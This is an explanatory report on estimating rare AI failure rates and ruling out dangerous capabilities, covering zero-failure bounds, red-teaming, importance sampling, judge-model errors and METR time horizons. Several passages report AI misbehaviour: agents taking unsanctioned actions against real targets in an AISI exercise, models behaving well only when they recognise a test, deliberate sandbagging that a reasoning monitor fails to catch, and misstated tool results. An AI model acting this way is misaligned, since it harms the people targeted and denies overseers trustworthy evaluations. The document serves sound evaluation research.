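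The rule of three ignores what a tester knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that the calculation should include this knowledge, which is especially valuable when there are no failures to count. Priors meant to express ignorance can then give conflicting answers. After 198 trials without a failure, a prior that makes every failure rate equally plausible gives an expected rate of 1 in 200, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 398.

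*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when people combine risks. Suppose a model is tested for ten kinds of harmful behaviour, with no failures in 1,000 trials of each. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% for each kind, and adding the ten bounds gives 3%. But if the ten rates really added up to 3%, the chance of passing all ten tests would be about one in 10 trillion. The correct 95% upper bound on the total is still about 0.3%.

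Earlier evidence can lower the bound. In the simplest Bayesian version, the tester counts that evidence as b extra clean trials, and the bound becomes about 3/(n + b). Suppose a developer recorded 100,000 uses of an older model without a failure and believes that the new version behaves the same way. After 1,000 clean trials of the new version, the bound is about one in 34,000, compared with one in 334 from the new trials alone.

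Almost all of that confidence comes from the belief that the two versions are alike, and 1,000 new trials are too few to correct that belief if it is wrong. If the update introduced a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses, the new version would still have a 90% chance of passing every trial, and the developer would then report an upper bound less than a third of the true failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. An engineer wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. Under one prior, the engineer must believe before the test that the chance is 46%, and 1,000 hours without a failure raise this to 50%. Under another prior, the starting belief must be 49.9%. With a prior that expresses ignorance, 1,000 failure-free hours give only even odds of another 1,000 hours without a failure.

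A developer's record of safe products could justify a strong prior, but the record has to be long. If a development method has worked n times out of n, and the engineer started with no opinion about how reliable it was, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that is 11/12, so the chance that the next one is unsafe is about 8%. The calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers have no convincing way to measure how similar software products are, and they think even this discouraging result is probably too optimistic.

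### Ten affected runs out of 122

Tests with a few failures also leave wide margins of error. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models made a total of 122 runs. In ten runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two, both in one run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives Clopper-Pearson intervals for the share of runs affected.

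| Models | Runs | Runs affected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The Wilson interval for all seven models is slightly narrower, from 4.5% to 14.4%. For a kind of action that occurred in only one of the 122 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.02% to 4.5%. The upper end is more than 200 times the lower, so one occurrence shows that the action is possible but gives little idea of how often to expect it.

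The other five models had no failures, but this is weak evidence that any one of them is safe. They averaged fewer than nine runs each, and even nine runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above 28%. The overall figure of 8.2% also depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. Mythos 5 had more than a third of them, and if all seven models had equal weight, the average would be 3.4%.

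These intervals assume that the runs were independent, and some weren't. One agent left public instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. Some of the ten affected runs may therefore have resulted from an earlier one. If so, the data contain less information than 122 independent runs would, and the intervals are too narrow.

### Independent trials that resemble real use

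Dependence between trials is harder to notice when a test has no failures. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios and rewords each one ten times to get 1,000 trials. If the model always behaves the same way across the ten wordings, the test has only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. Miller's correction for grouped questions doesn't help here, because every score is the same when there are no failures.

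The trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one setting doesn't predict its reliability in another, and give the example of operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others.

Suppose an AI model fails in 1% of very long conversations and never in shorter ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is very long, the overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A test of 3 million short conversations would find no failures, and applying the rule of three would wrongly put the overall rate below one in a million. A test of 300 very long conversations would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding the conditions that cause a failure can therefore matter more than running a larger test.

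AISI's conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the intended scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the 8.2% applies only to that exercise.

A test must also detect the failures that occur. In their 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheaper computing has made very large simulated tests feasible. Doubts then shift to the test software and to the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. If an automated monitor catches only half of a model's failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 6/n. Measuring the share it catches requires a set of known failures, which is hard to collect when failures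 are rare.

False alarms limit large tests too. A monitor that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms in a test of 3 million, and people would have to review them all before concluding that the test had no failures.

### When a model recognises the test

A trial can closely match real use and still be misleading if the model can tell the difference. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it believes it is in a test. Let q be the share of test trials it recognises, and m the share of real uses it mistakes for tests. If recognition has nothing to do with whether the model would otherwise fail, the limit after n clean trials becomes

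highest real-use rate ≈ (3/n) × (1 − m)/(1 − q)

Some models may fail only when they think they are not being tested. If such a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real uses for tests, it could pass 1,000 trials without a failure and still have a failure rate of up to 2.7% in real use, nine times the 0.3% limit given by the rule of three. If it recognises every test, trials without failures set no upper limit on that rate, whether there are 1,000 of them or 3 million.

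Adding trials can be useless even when the model recognises only some of them as tests. A scenario that gives a model an obvious chance to do something harmful may look artificial because the opportunity is so convenient. If the model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and the only tests it misses offer no chance to do harm, it will show no failures however many trials the evaluator runs.

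Both q and m are hard to measure. An evaluator can count the trials in which a model writes that it suspects a test, but this gives only a minimum for q, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model to sort test conversations from real ones measures whether it can tell them apart when prompted, but it may not do so unprompted or act on the result.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. An agent that believes its targets are fictional may attack them when it would leave real ones alone. AISI's analysis so far is mixed on how far its agents believed they were in a fictional test. If that belief caused the attacks, the 8.2% figure is higher than it would be if the same agents knew the targets were real. If some agents held back because they suspected a test, the figure is too low. More runs of the same exercise would have narrowed the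 interval without showing which of these had happened.

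## Can the rate of a rare failure be estimated from a small sample?

Ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 representative trials without a failure. Developers often search for failures instead. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave. In an automated audit, an AI model looks for problems in a large set of transcripts. Either method can quickly find a failure that would appear in ordinary use only after millions of conversations. One confirmed example proves that the failure can happen and gives the developer something to fix.

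A red team's success rate doesn't show how often a failure happens in real use. Suppose a red team makes 5,000 attempts and 12 succeed. The resulting 0.24% describes the team's attempts, and the team could get the same result under very different real failure rates. If one real request in 1,000 resembles the successful prompts and the model fails on half of those, the real failure rate is one in 2,000. If one in a million resembles them, it is one in 2 million.

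OpenAI has a set of "Challenging Prompts", real requests that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares how often models gave unsafe answers on this set and in ChatGPT. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe answers on the set fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to zero for GPT-5.4, while the rate in ChatGPT fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. For extremist content, four successive models gave no unsafe answers on the set, but their rates in ChatGPT ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

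A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because it may have covered the wrong cases. Real conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses reasoning models to detect and diagnose failures from users' responses. But users don't notice every failure, so a count of their complaints gives only a minimum number of failures.

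### Extending the tail

Asking each question once can miss failures because a model's answers vary. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer, but to 74% of them at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times.

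Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures that haven't yet appeared in a test. They call the chance that a particular query produces the bad output its elicitation probability. The evaluator estimates this for each query in a sample, takes the ten largest values, and extends their pattern to rarer queries. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for a transformed version of the probabilities, which gives

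−log Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and the ten largest values determine c and k. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The exponent of ten goes from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60.

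Extending the line magnifies small errors in the data. If the value for one query in 1,000 were really one in 32,000, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would be one in 340, so a threefold error in the data would produce a nearly sixfold error in the forecast.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed values, had an average error of 2.4 orders. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average,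 or a factor of about 3,000. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer.

They also forecast the chance that the model gives at least one bad output when it answers each query once. When they used 1,000 queries to predict the result for up to 500,000, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate, but many other wordings would satisfy a real user equally well. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead counted any answer containing a key term, and sampled 100 to 500 answers per query. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5. This experiment covered 10,000 queries, and its probabilities were large enough to measure by repeated sampling, so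 it is weaker evidence about very rare failures.

The method goes wrong if the ten largest values don't belong to the same tail as the failures that matter. Suppose 20 queries in a million contain an unusual phrase that makes a model fail half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none of them. The evaluator would then be extending a line through ordinary queries, and even a good fit would reveal nothing about the phrase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a sample may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which stops being true if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it for new tasks.

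### Reweighting a skewed sample

Estimating elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive. At 10,000 answers per query, 1,000 queries require 10 million answers. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing more often from cases where failure is likely and then correcting for having done so:

failure rate = average of [p(x)/q(x) × failure(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of case x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the skewed sample, and failure(x) is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average is over the skewed sample.

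Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a risky subject. A model fails on 10% of these and never on anything else, so its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. An evaluator draws 1,000 requests, half of them risky, and sees 50 failures. Risky requests are 5,000 times as common in the sample as in real use, so the evaluator gives each failure a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is (50 × 1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 100,000, and its standard error is about 14% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million requests for the same precision.

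This method can miss failures that the skewed sample rarely includes. Suppose the model also fails on one ordinary request in 50,000, so the true overall rate is three in 100,000. The 500 ordinary requests in the sample have a 99% chance of containing no failure, in which case the estimate will usually stay near one in 100,000. In the remaining 1% of samples, a single ordinary failure has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about one in 500. The method is unbiased because these errors cancel out over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is wrong, and the standard error from a typical sample does not reflect the missed failures.

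*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers, which are tiny compared with commercial models. Each experiment treated one chosen token as the failure, and the task was to estimate how often the model would rank that token first on random inputs. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. The reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion output would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest outputs are rough.

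The two importance-sampling methods did best. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changes tokens one at a time, taking the rest of the input into account, and did better on the larger models. The third-best method splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) into two parts and recombines them across inputs, which turns 65,536 real samples into more than 4 billion synthetic ones without looking for failures. This is accurate only if the two parts are independent. A bell curve fitted to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score did worst, and barely beat guessing the same probability every time.

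Methods that don't need an example of a failure could still be valuable. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But the codes behave like random numbers, so the probability is easy to estimate without finding such an input.

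*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities before scoring them. An evaluator could not do this in practice, because the true probabilities are what they are trying to find out. Parulekar and Liu propose splitting a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If an internal state has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of five thresholds, given that it passed the one before, its chance of passing all five is one in 100,000. Their method was more accurate than the recombination method on the one- and four-layer models when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could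 score better because it tends to overestimate.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models, namely Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and Microsoft's Phi-4. They made an "unsafe" version of each model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, sampled answers from that version, and reweighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

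The comparison with brute force used 10,000 answers per query and left out queries where none was harmful, so it can't confirm the method's much smaller estimates. For example, the method put Phi-4's chance of answering one demeaning request harmfully at five in a trillion. After an ordinary rewording, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. The researchers confirmed by direct sampling that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers more often, so small changes in wording matter, even if the exact size of such jumps is uncertain.

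The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators rarely have for leading commercial models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the original model and concentrating effort on partly written answers that look promising. It describes the field as at an early stage.

None of these methods directly gives the failure rate in real use. Wu and Hilton could calculate p(x), the probability of an input, because they built their inputs from randomly chosen tokens, but nobody can calculate the probability that a real person will send a particular message. Angell and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the risk for one query at a time, so they don't estimate how often people send each query.

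### Replaying real conversations

A developer with millions of users can sample real queries instead. OpenAI researchers described this approach in December 2025 and called it "production evaluations". They take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. A judge model then counts the failures. OpenAI notes that more computing power improves the coverage of this method, whereas hand-written tests improve only with more human work.

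Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against what happened after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
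| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is partly because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, so even a crude forecast would rank them roughly correctly. Predicting changes is harder. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replayed conversations got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and those from the Challenging Prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the replayed conversations gave the right direction in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

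For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Where rates changed substantially, it did better in 8 of 11 comparisons, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much. The researchers finalised these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the method after GPT-5.4's release.

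The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The observed rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance can't explain an error this large. If the simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, the forecast rested on about three cases, and the observed rate would have produced about 70. The researchers found a similar error when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from the period when it was in use, so the main cause was a difference between the simulated and real environments, not a change in what users asked. They estimate that without that difference, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

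Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that change. Running an unreleased model on real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In tests on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A detector could no longer tell simulated runs from real ones when the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The detector mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

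Replaying also depends on how similar future use is to past use. The ChatGPT sample excluded business accounts, file attachments and users who had opted out of data sharing. Outside researchers can't see private conversations, but they can use public collections, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public set from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data.

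Even a large replay of real conversations will probably miss the rarest failures. To look for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the researchers examined about 700,000 real conversations and set their detection limit at 0.003%. A behaviour that occurs at that rate would appear about 20 times on average and almost certainly at least ten times, which they assumed was enough for the audit to notice it. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

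### When most alarms are false

People can't read a million conversations, so these estimates rely on judge models. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a failure, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, it will flag about 101, of which only one is a real failure. An evaluator who reports the flagged share will overstate the failure rate about a hundredfold.

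A correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes this bias if the judge's error rates are known:

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the share of harmless outputs that the judge wrongly flags, and r is the share of failures that it catches. In the example, the flagged share is 1.0099%, f is 1% and r is 100%, so the formula gives the correct failure rate of 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

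But the evaluator has to estimate f, and the estimated failure rate depends on a tiny difference between two much larger numbers. If the estimate of f is 0.9% instead of 1%, the formula gives a failure rate of one in 900, about 11 times too high. If the estimate is 1.1%, the result is negative. Errors of this size are normal, because an estimate of f from 1,000 harmless outputs has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to a quarter of the failure rate would take about 16 million expert-graded outputs. Those would include some 1,600 real failures, so the experts could estimate the rate by counting them, without the judge. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this problem, because it also requires measuring the judge's errors on expert-graded outputs.

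Knowing f exactly wouldn't be enough either. In a million outputs, the judge would raise about 10,000 false alarms. That number would typically vary by about 100 from one sample to another, which is about as large as the number of real failures in the sample.

Published evaluations run into the same limits. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that decides whether two review comments are similar has a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged nothing. The correction then has nothing to adjust, and only independent human checks can show how many failures the judge missed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes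 unstable when the judge can barely tell failures from harmless outputs (r is close to f). *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorised limits, uses the corrected figure only to check how sensitive its main result is to judge errors.

Improving the judge that labels failures helps more than improving the formula used to estimate their rate. Pinterest uses an AI model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore write the model's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping the share of violations it catches above a minimum. They also treat any sudden rise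 in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the items that contributed most to it.

The share of replies that a judge flags limits its false-alarm rate. If OpenAI's judge flags 4.6 replies per 100,000 for extremist content, its false-alarm rate on that traffic can't be much higher than 4.6 per 100,000. That is far below 1%, but all of those flags could still be wrong. The close match between forecast and observed rates doesn't show whether the flags are correct, because the same judge produced both rates and would make similar mistakes each time.

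### Checking what the judge passed

Experts can remove the false alarms by checking the flagged outputs. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, they also have to check a random sample of the rest. This method, called two-stage sampling, doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates.

Suppose a million outputs contain 100 failures. The judge catches 80 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Experts who check every flag will find the 80 failures after reading about 1% of the outputs, which gives a reliable minimum. The other 20 failures are among the roughly 990,000 outputs that the judge passed. If experts check 3,000 of these at random and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 missed failures. The total could be from 80 to nearly 1,100.

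The 3,000 checks have a 6% chance of including any of the 20 missed failures. If they include one, it counts as 330 failures in the estimate, and the estimated total rises from 80 to 410. Lowering the upper limit on missed failures to about 100 would take 30,000 checks that find no failures.

Experts can find more of the missed failures by concentrating on outputs that the judge considered suspicious but didn't flag. Dobi and colleagues choose which content to label in a similar way. They give riskier items a higher chance of selection, leave every item some chance, and reweight the labelled items in the final estimate, as in importance sampling. This makes the estimate more precise if the risk scores are good, but it raises the upper limit on missed failures when the checks find none. Suppose the experts split their 3,000 checks equally between the most suspicious 10% of the passed outputs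 and the other 90%. The less suspicious group then gets 1,500 checks for about 890,000 outputs, and if the experts find no failures, the upper limit is nearly 1,800 missed failures instead of 1,000.

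## What do these limits mean for judging whether a model is dangerous?

Developers test new models partly to find out whether the models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Nobody can safely test either ability directly, so OpenAI tests related skills and chooses an indicative threshold for each test.

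OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes four tests for the High level in biology. OpenAI trains its models to refuse many such questions, so it also calculates an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
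| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The thresholds have margins of error too. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI used the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts, and in a group that small there is a 7% chance that nobody reaches the true 80th percentile. How refusals are scored can also decide the result. On the tacit-knowledge test, Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive answers, and the threshold is 48. Astra would have reached the threshold only if it had answered at least ten of those 16 correctly, which is plausible because it was right on 38 of the 44 questions it did answer.

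### Why a top score can't rule danger out

One confirmed success can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser but did not suggest how. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some security protections, and 12 hours later it had one that worked on the official release.

Ruling out a dangerous ability requires a test that the model fails and that is no harder than the real task, so that any model capable of the harm would pass. In one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, models predict how well altered virus shells will package genetic material. Astra scored a rank correlation of 0.528 over 1,100 sequences, against a threshold of 0.600. If the sequences can be treated as independent, the standard error is about 0.02, so Astra is more than three standard errors short. This is good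 evidence that Astra can't do this task at the threshold level, at least with the methods OpenAI tried.

A saturated test, where the best models score near the ceiling, can't support a claim that those models are safe, because they fail almost none of its questions. But even a perfect score on questions about laboratory protocols doesn't prove that a model can guide a novice through the work, which may be much harder than the questions.

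Low scores can also mislead. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might raise the scores. In a now-retired protein test, the model had to identify which of five candidates binds to a target, without knowing that exactly one did. Astra scored 0.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Picking one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time, so these scores may depend more on how many candidates the models chose to name than on their knowledge of biochemistry.

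A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can sandbag but not whether it would do so unprompted. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

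### Testing for "no more capable"

Some rule-out claims compare a new model with an earlier one, reasoning that if the earlier model was safe enough to release, a new one that can do no more should be too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic makes a similar argument for Claude Opus 5, which it describes as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

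A test that finds no significant difference between two models doesn't establish that the new one is no more capable than the old one. Suppose both get the same score on 198 questions but differ on 40 of them, with each model correct on 20. The significance test gives p = 1, the weakest possible evidence of a difference. But the standard error of the difference is √40/198, or 3.2 points, so the new model could still be several points better on similar questions.

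An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then assumes that the true difference is at least that large until the data show otherwise. For a dangerous ability, only an increase matters, so the new model passes if

observed lead + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The left-hand side is a one-sided 95% upper limit, which is 5.3 points in the example. If the margin is 5 points, the evaluator can't claim that the new model is no more capable, even though the two scores are identical.

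If the models really are equal, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing is about 6.2 × D/margin², where D is the share of questions on which they disagree and 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.84)². If they disagree on 20% of questions, a 5-point margin takes about 500 questions and a 2-point margin takes about 3,100.

Drug regulators have long used a two-sided version for generic medicines. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the generic's absorption to the original's must usually lie between 80% and 125%. A trial too small to measure the ratio precisely will fail this standard, though it would easily pass a test that requires only no significant difference.

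The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, or they may be tempted to set it just above the upper limit. Choosing a good margin is harder for AI than for medicines, because nobody knows how many points on a virology test correspond to a real increase in danger.

Saturation can also make an equivalence test too easy to pass. Under a 5-point margin, a model's odds of success can rise by 22% if it starts at a score of 50%, but more than sixfold if it starts at 94%. Two models that both score 99% could still differ greatly on harder tasks, so the comparison has to use tasks that both models sometimes fail.

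### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which has no fixed maximum. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This measure is relevant to whether AI could automate AI research, one of the dangers that developers' thresholds cover.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR usually pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

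P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is 50% when t equals h. If b is 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon has a 65% chance on an 8-hour task and a 35% chance on a 32-hour one. This is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

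Estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, requires tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more. METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers about 11 months of progress. It also includes 40 hours, so this result does not rule out that the model completes a week's work half the time. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

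This problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for the model, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The upper limit on METR's scale rises sharply because the model fails too few tasks to show where its ability ends, whereas scores on an ordinary benchmark bunch together near the maximum.

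These intervals describe how much an estimate would vary if METR replaced all its tasks with similar ones. METR's current suite kept many of the old tasks, but when METR (2026) moved to that suite and its current testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Two models that attempt the same tasks can still be compared more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because their results can be paired, as on any benchmark.

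Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also require different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 26 models on the 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs almost steadily. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolates from the first increase to predict when a model will reach a danger threshold will predict too early a date.

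Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's task suite is saturated only at 50% reliability and still has plenty of room at 80%. With a slope of 0.6, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would be about 3 hours at 80%, well within the range of the suite's tasks. The 80% standard is more relevant for work that has to be dependable. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need much less reliability, depending on why the model fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repeated attempts help.

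METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measured on such tasks greatly overstate what models achieve on real research. He cites OpenAI's internal data, where the horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend extrapolated from METR's chart. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

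METR has since added harder tasks, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a new suite with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. METR staff thought none of the model-designed evaluations were useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

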